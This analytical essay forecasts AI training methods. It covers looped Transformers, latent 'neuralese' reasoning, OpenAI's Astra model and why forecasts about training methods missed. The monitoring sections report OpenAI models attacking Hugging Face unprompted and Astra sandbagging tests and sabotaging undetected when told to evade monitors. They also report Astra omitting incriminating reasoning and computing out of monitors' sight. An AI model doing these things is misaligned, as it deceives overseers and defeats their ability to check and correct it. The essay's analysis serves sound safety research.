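Coconut is mainly a training method. Hao and colleagues started with a model that reasoned in words and replaced its written steps, a few at a time, with lists of numbers. During training, gradients pass back through these lists, so each one becomes whatever most helps the next step, whether or not it corresponds to a word. A single list can also represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel before choosing one. Coconut did better than written reasoning, with fewer steps, on some logic problems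 that require a lot of backtracking.

Recurrent depth is an architecture, which people also call a looped Transformer. Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a 3.5-billion-parameter example, Huginn, in February 2025. Two layers turn the incoming token into a list *e*. A block of four layers then runs *r* times, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

*s*₀ = random numbers
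*sᵢ* = Block(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*
probabilities = Output(*sᵣ*)

Huginn stores the parameters of only eight layers, but it repeats four of them *r* times, so the data pass through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers. That is 132 layers at 32 loops, the average during training, and 260 at 64 loops, which the finished model could also use. To limit the computing resources needed for training, Geiping and colleagues sent gradients back through only the last few loops.

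The two designs differ in how long a model can compute without writing text. Huginn has to write a token once its loops are finished, while a Coconut model can keep feeding numbers back to itself for as many steps as its developers allow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the difference in terms of depth, the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. Looping the whole model three times makes that chain three times as long as one forward pass, and a thousand Coconut steps make it a thousand times as long.

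### Reasons to switch and reasons to wait

The simplest argument for neuralese is that a model that can use both text and internal numbers can do everything a text-only model can, and more. People developed written language to communicate with each other, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best medium for a machine's calculations.

The best counterargument was that Coconut would make training more expensive. Pretraining can normally process thousands of tokens at the same time, because the whole text is already available. Coconut's steps have to run in order, because each one needs the numbers from the step before, and this would leave expensive chips partly idle. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where a model has to write its answers one token at a time anyway, so the objection gets weaker as developers move computation there from pretraining. Until recently, developers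 had used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were now equal.

A model can also learn to reason in text during pretraining, because the internet contains an enormous amount of human reasoning in words. It contains none in lists of internal numbers, so a model would have to learn neuralese almost from scratch. The model would then have to translate its results back into words, since its users want essays, emails and code. Long chains of recurrent steps are also hard to train. Researchers had shown by 1994 that gradients become unstable over such chains, and they would probably have found an easy remedy by now if one existed.

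These are good arguments against Coconut, but the one about parallel training hardly applies to recurrent depth. All the tokens of a text can pass through the loop in parallel, because none has to wait for another's final result. Looped models can also learn from ordinary text in the usual way. A forecaster who concluded that developers would not change the Transformer's forward pass because Coconut was hard to train would have overlooked recurrent depth, which is easier to train.

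Looping has its own drawbacks. Each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, so a model with many loops completes fewer training steps in a run of a few months. Research had also long suggested that, for the same amount of computation, extra parameters help more than extra loops. This may be why later models used so few loops. Ouro, from ByteDance, has four, and Loopie, a July 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, has two.

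### Monitoring as a reason to keep text

Readable reasoning also lets developers check what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. The paper had an unusual mix of authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

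OpenAI had already designed a product around the idea. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, explains that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users partly so that nobody would be tempted to train it to look good. If training rewards only the result, a model has no direct incentive to leave a bad intention out of its reasoning. Pachocki writes that preventing rivals from copying the model was a secondary motive.

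Monitoring has since helped in a real emergency. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

However, safety is a weak reason to expect that developers will keep models reasoning in text. If neuralese made models much more capable, a company that refused it would fall behind, and the joint paper the companies signed does not bind them. The safety argument is more persuasive when the capability gain is small, or when a developer can get most of the gain while leaving the text largely intact.

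### What forecasters expected

Several forecasts on this subject have dates and probabilities, which is rare for training methods. They share a vocabulary but rest on different rules.

In February 2025, Manifold traders were betting on whether the best reasoning model would use "latent space", meaning its internal numbers, by January 2026. To count, a model must process a list of numbers, then apply the same parameters to the result at least once more before it writes a token. A mixture of text and internal numbers also counts. The same rule applies to Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space …?*, which covers later years.

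A stricter Manifold market, from the paper on safety cases, covers whether any of the three to five best models uses neuralese. A model counts only if its architecture lets numbers go through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token.

Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* (2025) is about the first public release, while Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" …?* requires a leading model with millions of users. The Manifold question also uses a looser test for neuralese, based on whether people can follow the model's thinking.

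The safety researcher Fabien Roger wrote the most precise resolution rule, for the Manifold question *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, which concerns the first AI that makes AI progress 30 times faster. That AI "primarily uses text" if it performs at least a million operations in sequence to produce its answer, and never more than 100,000 in sequence without the information passing through readable words. The words must make sense to some human readers, but they need not be a faithful account of the model's reasons.

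| What had to happen | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The best model reasons in latent space | February 2025 | 18% by January 2026 |
| The same | April 2026 | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 |
| One of the leading models uses neuralese | December 2025 | 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027, 54% by January 2028 |
| Public release of a model with "neuralese recurrence" | August 2025 | Median 19 June 2027 |
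| The same | November 2025 | Median 1 December 2027 |
| People cannot follow a leading model's thinking | February 2026 | 70% by the end of 2030 |
| The first transformative AI primarily uses text | May 2025 | 56% |
| The same | Late 2025 | 47% |

The same prices implied a 54% chance of neuralese by 1 January 2028, which leaves a 46% chance that all the leading models would still reason in text at the end of 2027. Traders were close to undecided, and AI 2027's date of March 2027 was only a little early by their standards.

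The Metaculus forecasters were very uncertain. In August 2025, they put a 25% chance on a date before 18 September 2026 and a 25% chance on one after 11 September 2028. By November, the number of forecasters had grown from 13 to 49, and their median date was more than five months later than in August. At one point that autumn, the median was 11 October 2027. The Manifold markets were also small, with 7 to 22 traders each.

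Only the first forecast in the table had reached its deadline before Astra came out. No leading model was known to reason in latent space by January 2026, so its 18% probability has a Brier score of 0.03.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

The Information published its report on 1 September 2026, citing one anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the summary in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, which gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model but reduces the model's need to write notes to itself.

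Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

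Pachocki replied the next day that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). TNW adds that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper on monitoring.

The reply left open whether Astra is a looped model. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny it and that OpenAI, when asked for more detail, pointed back to the same post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to a confirmation. But some of Kahn's technical description is wrong for Astra. He writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but OpenAI discusses Astra's written chain of thought at length in its safety documents.

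Astra is therefore probably a looped model, and outsiders have guessed that it uses three or four loops. If OpenAI confirms that Astra is looped, recurrent depth will have reached level 3 on the adoption scale 19 months after Geiping and colleagues published their paper. Level 3 requires an official statement, which OpenAI has not yet made.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many loops Astra could use. This matters because a developer could train a model to use many loops, sell it with only a few, and raise the number when a competitor catches up. Huginn can run with twice as many loops as it averaged in training, and raising the number this way would take far less work than training a new model with more layers.

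Other developers have made smaller moves in the same direction. The Chinese open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro are both looped. Moonshot's Kimi K3 isn't looped, but it has layers that pass a running summary from token to token. Redwood Research estimates that these layers make it moderately deeper than a standard Transformer, and finds that somewhat concerning. There is no public evidence that a leading developer uses Coconut or anything like it in its main model.

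### Counting operations in sequence

Pachocki's number makes it possible to test Astra against the rules that set a limit. Roger counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying a large table of parameters by a list of numbers, and only those that have to happen one after another. He counts two for attention and two for the other half of each layer, so GPT-3's forward pass comes to about 400. A slightly finer count gives attention three operations, or five for the whole layer. Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the deepest open models of 2025, has 94 layers:

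94 layers × 5 operations = 470 operations per pass

Roger's limit is 100,000. A stricter proposal, on the grounds that 100,000 would already be a huge departure from current models, is 10,000. At five operations per layer, the limits compare with real and imaginary models as follows:

| Model | Operations in sequence without text |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 470 |
| Huginn with 32 loops (132 layers) | 660 |
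| Huginn with 64 loops (260 layers) | 1,300 |
| A model as deep as Qwen3, looped 22 times | 10,340 |
| A model as deep as Qwen3, looped 213 times | 100,110 |
| A model as deep as Qwen3, with 1,000 Coconut steps | 470,000 |

Huginn's entry is surprisingly low because the block it loops has only four layers. Running that block 32 times makes the model not much deeper than an ordinary large model, so the number of loops alone is a poor measure of depth.

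Astra is almost certainly well below both limits, although OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it can exceed 10,000 operations only if GPT-4 needed more than 5,000. At five operations per layer, GPT-4 would have over 1,000 layers, about ten times as many as GPT-3.

This calculation covers what happens before the model writes one token. Geiping and colleagues also describe a memory-saving method that would undermine it. A looped model stores results from each loop so that later tokens can use them. If it has ten loops but room for only five sets of results, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop of the next token then reads results from the sixth loop of the previous token, so information passes from a later loop to an earlier one without being written as text. The chain of unwritten reasoning can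 then grow with every token. Pachocki did not say whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses this method, but anyone judging the forecast would want to know whether it does.

Figures for depth from different sources are also easy to mix up. Redwood Research counts much smaller steps, each of which combines only two numbers, and gives this approximation for a standard Transformer:

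depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

Here *width* is how many numbers the model holds for each token, and *length* is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms round up. The same kind of model that scored 470 above, with 94 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, scores 94 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708 on this formula. Redwood finds that no open model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Someone who compared 17,000 with the limit of 10,000 would wrongly conclude that some of today's text-based models already use neuralese.

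Falling under a limit doesn't make a model safe to ignore. One estimate, offered with caution, is that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without writing anything down. Redwood points out that open models have barely become deeper in recent years, so doubling the depth through loops would equal years of the usual growth. On this view, Pachocki's factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds, even though it rules out neuralese as Roger defined it.

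### Which forecasts Astra settles

The table assumes that The Information's account is right and that Pachocki's figure covers everything between one readable token and the next.

| Rule | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| The best model uses the same parameters again on its internal numbers | Yes, if the judge considers Astra the best reasoning model |
| Numbers can go round "an arbitrary number of times" | Unclear |
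| Over 10,000 operations in sequence without text | No |
| Over 100,000 operations in sequence without text | No |
| Neuralese as AI 2027 describes it | No, but the date is March 2027 |
| People cannot follow the model's thinking | Not fully, and the deadline is the end of 2030 |

Two loops are enough to count in the latent-space market. The original rule was less clear, because it excluded work done "within a single forward pass", and all of Astra's loops arguably belong to one pass. In November 2025 a trader asked about Geiping and colleagues' design, and the market's creator answered, after what he called a quick glance, that it would probably count. Earlier traders were betting on a slightly different question. If the creator decides that Astra was the best reasoning model at any time before January 2027, the 39% forecast from April 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.37, and otherwise it gets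 0.15.

A judge could resolve the stricter Manifold market either way. The model only has to be one of the leading ones, and Astra surely is. The rule is about what the architecture "allows", so a design that could run for a hundred loops might qualify even if OpenAI limits it to three. One of the market's examples also favours a yes, because under it a model counts if it writes tokens but also feeds internal numbers back into earlier layers, as a loop does. But if Astra's design fixes the number of loops, numbers cannot pass through the loop an arbitrary number of times. A judge would need to know whether the design fixes that number, and OpenAI has not published this.

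Forecasters on the Metaculus question probably took "neuralese recurrence" to mean what AI 2027 describes, in which a model passes long strings of numbers to itself from one step to the next. Astra is not known to do that. If looping also counts, Astra met the condition in September 2026, nine months before the median date forecast in August 2025. But Geiping and colleagues had released Huginn, which also loops, to the public four months before the question opened. Counting looping would therefore have settled the question before anyone could answer it, unless small research models don't qualify.

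Astra meets Roger's first condition for using text, and it can meet the second, since at 1,000 operations per token it would reach a million after 1,000 tokens. But his question remains open because it is about the first system that speeds up AI progress by a factor of 30, and that may be a later model with more loops. Astra is still mild evidence for text, because a leading company adopted recurrence and stopped far short of the limit.

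The verdict could also depend on what evidence the judge accepts. Roger's rule allows him to rely on speculation about a model's architecture, so he can decide even when the company hasn't disclosed it. A judge who accepted only signed statements and technical reports could not count Astra as a looped model.

### When the text itself becomes less informative

People wanted forecasts about neuralese mainly to learn how long they would be able to monitor models. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra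 hides messages in innocent-looking text.

The chain of thought has also become shorter. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's reasoning often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra independently and found that it could solve much harder problems than its predecessor without showing its reasoning.

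OpenAI says it is confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the decline, which would rule out looping, an obvious explanation. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 monitoring paper and is now an OpenAI researcher, attributes the decline to models becoming more intelligent. Pachocki's essay of 6 September lists three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise some of those messages, so the pressure to look good in them also affects the reasoning. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve more without writing anything.

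Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, considers the same question as an outsider. According to the Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. As an example, he says that in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, yet nobody calls Sol harder to interpret. This explains why the reasoning is shorter, but not why incriminating details in particular go missing.

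Redwood Research is less willing to rule out the architecture as a cause. It calls the cause unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI knows far more about Astra than Redwood does, but it also has an interest in the answer. Pachocki's third cause is also compatible with looping, because a model with more layers of computation per token would solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Astra with a similar model without loops, which only OpenAI could do.

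A forecast that models would keep reasoning in text could have been correct and still misled a safety researcher. Astra writes in ordinary tokens and passes Roger's test, but OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, has called for developers to agree on shared limits.

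It therefore makes sense to forecast the architecture and the readability of the text separately. Redwood has proposed that companies publish how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training starts. If companies did so, a judge could settle a forecast like this one:

> By 31 December 2028, at least one of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI will offer the public a main model that, in ordinary use, performs more than 10,000 sequential operations without the information passing through a readable token. Operations are counted as in Roger's rule, and the sequence may span several tokens.

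The phrase "in ordinary use" excludes loops a model could run but doesn't, and the last clause covers both Coconut and the memory-saving scheme that Geiping and colleagues describe. The forecast would still need a named judge and a rule for companies that disclose nothing. The readability of the chain of thought needs a separate question, tied to a published test, such as one that measures the share of deliberate sabotage attempts a monitor catches by reading it.

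## Why forecasts missed

It is easy to explain a failed forecast after the fact. A good explanation should account for only some of the failures, because one that fits every case can't help predict which forecasts will fail. It should also be based on a warning sign that people could have seen before the outcome. Six explanations for the missed forecasts about AI training are worth testing against these two criteria. But experts may be unable to tell which methods will work, in which case no further explanation would be needed.

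### Can experts tell which idea will test better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave researchers descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had scored better on more of the benchmarks. Both ideas in each pair came from the experiments in a single conference paper, and the descriptions left out the results.

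Twenty-five language researchers judged 45 pairs. Five of them judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. All had experience with the topic, and 68% had published on it.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up papers | 29 | 64.4% |

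The experts' vote was no better than a coin flip. The 60% isn't evidence of skill either, because it uses the score of whichever expert did best on each topic. On nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of five people flipping coins would get about 69% right. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, while coin-flippers would match their own majority 69% of the time.

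The sample is too small for a conclusive comparison between the experts and the model. By the Wilson formula, the experts' result is compatible with an underlying accuracy of 35% to 63%, and the model's with 50% to 77%. The model's 77% accuracy on all 1,585 test pairs is better evidence of its ability, but no people attempted the full set. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got barely half of those pairs right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned for this task match or outperform frontier models, so training on past outcomes seems to help more than general ability.

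The answers used to score forecasts also came from the papers. If researchers had tuned their new method carefully and the older one badly, the new method still counted as the winner, and an expert who rightly distrusted such papers would have lost points.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, each project took about 100 hours, and 58 reviewers then rated the results. Before the work began, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 on average and that of the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. Reviewers had clearly overrated the model's ideas. The average for the human ideas hardly changed, though large errors in opposite directions could have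 cancelled out.

Neither experiment was about adoption, and someone forecasting adoption can usually see at least some early results. But a forecaster who has only a description of a method should give little weight to a feeling that it will work.

### Misjudging what colleagues believe

Forecasters often rely on what the field seems to expect. In mid-2022, Michael and colleagues tested how well language researchers knew their field's opinions. They analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had recently published at least two papers at the main conferences. Each person agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of colleagues would agree.

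| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

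The survey's least accurate guess was about how many researchers believed in scaling. Respondents thought nearly three times as many of their colleagues did as actually did, perhaps because believers were more vocal. More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

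Even an accurate survey of researchers' beliefs is weak evidence about which training methods will be adopted. A forecaster who knew the true 17% figure might have expected the field to move away from scaling, but developers went on making models bigger. Most respondents (73%) were academics, while leading companies decide how to train the largest models. Respondents partly recognized industry's influence, since 82% expected it to produce the most-cited research of the next ten years.

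### Missing complements

Some methods work only with enough computing power, enough data or a good base model. A forecaster who tests such a method without what it needs will conclude that it is poor. This explanation fits Vapnik's bet against neural networks, which then lacked fast computers and large labelled datasets. It also fits Irpan's doubts about reinforcement learning, which in 2018 usually started from an untrained model.

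In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language research before 2017, depends on compute. To reach a fairly high level of error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer, and to reach a lower error it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters, the researchers estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. Someone comparing the two on a small budget would have seen a useful improvement, but not one large enough to make a whole industry switch.

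Hardware can be the missing complement too. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try anything else. This is hard to test because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them. Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation for the Transformer's success. They counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, so the Transformer's lead in their experiment did not come from chips that run it faster. But they compared it with a plain LSTM rather than later improved versions, so an older design might still have done better if people had put as much work into it.

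A lack of resources doesn't explain why Kokotajlo's forecast that developers would train language models on games missed. The games, computing power and base models were all available, and Meta built a strong Diplomacy player.

If a method does better relative to its alternatives each time researchers increase the compute or data, and these are getting cheaper, then a poor result today is weak evidence of how it will do later. Anyone can check for this warning sign at three or four small scales before the outcome is known.

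### Weak baselines and small tests

An inventor may spend months tuning a new method and an afternoon tuning the old one it is compared with. The resulting lead disappears when a developer with a well-tuned system tries to reproduce it. The successors to Adam fit this pattern. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, who ran the 2025 comparison of optimisers, list ten whose inventors claimed a speedup. Nine of those claims were at least twofold, which is more than any optimiser achieved in the team's own tests.

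Even real improvements save less computation in combination than people expect. Gundlach and colleagues measured the savings from several changes one at a time. Multiplied together, those savings implied that a model with all the changes would need 21.7 times less computation, but the actual figure was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies the savings claimed in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

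Small tests can also make a method look worse than it is, as the LSTM comparison shows. They were part of the reason that an influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data allotted too little data to large models. DeepMind's Chinchilla research corrected the rule two years later.

Careful tests can disagree too. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports training 2,900 models and ranks two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen's team suspects that the results differ because of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its parameters. The benchmark's most thorough tuning used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Both rankings may be right for their own conditions, but a developer with thousands of processors would use much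 larger batches than either team did.

This cause doesn't explain why developers didn't adopt step-level rewards for training, because the method's advantage held up in a fair comparison.

A forecaster can check the paper for who tuned the older method and whether the new method's lead shrinks as the models get larger. A shrinking lead does not reliably predict that developers will reject a method, because Muon's lead shrank in Kaiyue Wen's tests and leading developers still adopted it.

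### Improvement of the incumbent

The old method keeps improving while a challenger matures, and developers can also add the challenger's main advantage to the old method. Forecasts that something would replace the Transformer fit this explanation. So does the fear that pretraining would run out of text, since developers responded by rewording and reusing the text they had.

Gundlach and colleagues tested some of the changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017, including changes to how the network represents word order and how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Used alone, most of them cut the computation needed by less than half. A rival architecture that needed half as much computation as the original Transformer could still have fallen behind once developers had combined several of these changes in the Transformer. But rival architectures can use many of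 the same changes, so a rival is at a disadvantage only if its supporters are slower to adopt them.

Efros's gelato bet is a clear exception. The bet fixed the score to beat at R-CNN's, so later changes in labelled pretraining could not have made him lose.

Forecasters can spot this problem in advance by checking the age of the version that the challenger beat. They can also ask whether developers could get the same benefit without switching. If developers can add a few of the new layers to an existing design, as the makers of hybrid models have done, partial use is much more likely than complete replacement.

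### A simpler method for the same job

A forecaster may correctly identify a need but back an overly elaborate way of meeting it. Forecasters who backed step-level rewards were right that developers needed a better training signal for reasoning, but a program that checked the final answer was enough. Mathematics and programming problems gave models the practice that games were meant to provide, without requiring developers to build a game-playing system. Layer-by-layer pretraining became unnecessary once researchers could train a whole network at once.

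Some direct evidence suggests that experts overrate complicated ideas. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematical idea had performed worse, and the experts often chose it anyway. The experts saw only descriptions without results, and impressive mathematics is most likely to sway people under those conditions. The fine-tuned model made this mistake less often, although it also slightly favored complex ideas.

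The forecast that DPO would replace reinforcement learning goes against this explanation. DPO was simpler, but simplicity is an advantage only when both methods do the same job. Developers kept reinforcement learning because it could also learn from programs that check answers.

Forecasters should check whether anyone has tried a cruder version of the method. For step-level rewards, the cruder version was to reward only final answers. About six months before Lightman and colleagues published their results, DeepMind researchers had shown that this was enough to get correct answers in school mathematics. If nobody has tested the crude version, a forecaster should assume that developers will try it first, because it takes the fewest resources.

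### Forecasters judging their own method

Inventors know more about their method than anyone else, but they also want it to succeed, which can bias their forecasts. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS conference how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted about 25%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions.

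Conference acceptance depends on the judgement of a few reviewers, which is very different from adoption by companies. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) provides evidence closer to adoption, from surveys of technology experts in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. The higher respondents rated their own expertise, the more optimistic they were, and top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to experts' personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to use it. The second cause matters most for adoption forecasts.

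Efros and the inventors of optimisers fit the explanation that forecasters overrate methods they have a stake in. Efros, for example, helped build the leading attempt at winning his own bet. Irpan doesn't fit it, because he was too pessimistic about what reinforcement learning could add to language models, even though he worked on robotics at a company that had invested heavily in the method.

A forecaster's stake in a method is visible from the start. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand the method, so a better check is whether anyone without one has used the method in a model they were depending on. Muon met this standard within months, when Moonshot used it to train a large model.

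### Value unrelated to performance

Developers also care about cost, memory, reliability and whether they can supervise the result. A forecaster who looks only at test scores will miss these concerns. Kokotajlo forecast that AI assistants would play video games with their users, but he had overlooked how much it would cost to process the images. OpenAI's researchers say the company limited looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, so a forecaster who considered only the benefits of extra depth would have expected more loops. These concerns can also speed up adoption. Moonshot liked Muon partly because it saved memory.

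Kokotajlo's forecast about online learning fits less well. Developers had good commercial reason to want a model that keeps learning while people use it, because customers would find it useful, but Raschka saw no substantial breakthrough by the end of 2025.

Forecasters can look for this cause by asking what a developer would have to give up. For looping, this was public more than a year before Astra, when researchers from rival companies signed the paper on monitoring chains of thought. But a public statement of concern is weaker evidence than a practical drawback, because a company can change its mind when a competitor gets ahead.

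### What older technology forecasts show

Other researchers have checked much larger collections of forecasts, though not about AI training. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the original project checked 310 forecasts and an extension checked 1,055.

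Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn little from past forecasts of ten years or more. Most were vague, few came with probabilities, and forecasters often had little reason to be accurate. He also couldn't tell how hard the forecasts had been. Studies such as Fye's compare forecasts with random guesses, but he found their method of constructing those guesses unconvincing.

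He had also commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked 435 forecasts from reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space technology. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years and still count.

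| Method | Successes | Checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so these figures are not conclusive evidence against experts. The result for quantitative trends also depends heavily on one NASA report, which had a success rate of 68%. Without it, the rate for quantitative trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

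Success rates in this study barely varied with the time horizon. They were 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for forecasts of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The scoring rule helps to explain this, because it gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast a six-year window.

Experts on AI training also seem to be better at predicting whether a method will work than when. Efros was right that pretraining without labels could match pretraining with them, but wrong about the date. It therefore makes sense to ask experts which methods are serious candidates and to estimate the dates from past adoption lags, as Epoch AI did for number formats. These estimates will be rough because the lags vary widely. After their first convincing publication, Muon took seven months to reach a leading developer's main model and RLHF took more than five years.

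The advantage of extrapolating trends is less likely to carry over to forecasts of adoption, because it depends on having a quantity that people have measured for years, such as population or computing power. Adoption is decided by a handful of leading developers, some of which don't disclose their decisions. Pathak and colleagues did extrapolate a trend to estimate how much video their method needed, but other researchers reached the same goal first by changing the training objective.

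Forecasts about computing have a good reputation, but it may not extend to forecasts about training methods. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists in 1967 had called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Such forecasts can be correct without predicting how engineers will build the innovation, which a forecast about training methods has to do.

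### Could the misses be chance?

The settled misses about AI training are too few to prove that any of the six causes is real. If a forecaster gives ten events a 50% chance each, about five should fail, and those failures need no explanation. Hardly any of the forecasters stated a probability, so nobody can tell their mistakes from reasonable bets that failed. At least two of the State of AI Report's misses may also have resulted from how the forecasts were judged, since the verdicts on JAX and on DeepMind's model depended on what outsiders could count.

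Having six causes also makes it easy to find one that fits. Suppose each would seem to fit a third of all misses by luck. If the causes are independent, the share of misses that match at least one of them is:

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%

A fair test of the warning signs would also include how often they appeared before forecasts that came true, which nobody has counted for a large set of methods. Muon had two of the signs, a claim from its own inventors and a lead that shrank with scale, but still reached level 3.

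Missing compute, weak baselines and optimism about one's own work hold up best as explanations, because the evidence for them doesn't come from the failed forecasts. Researchers have measured the first two in controlled experiments and the third in surveys. These studies show that all three occur, but not how many forecasts missed because of them.

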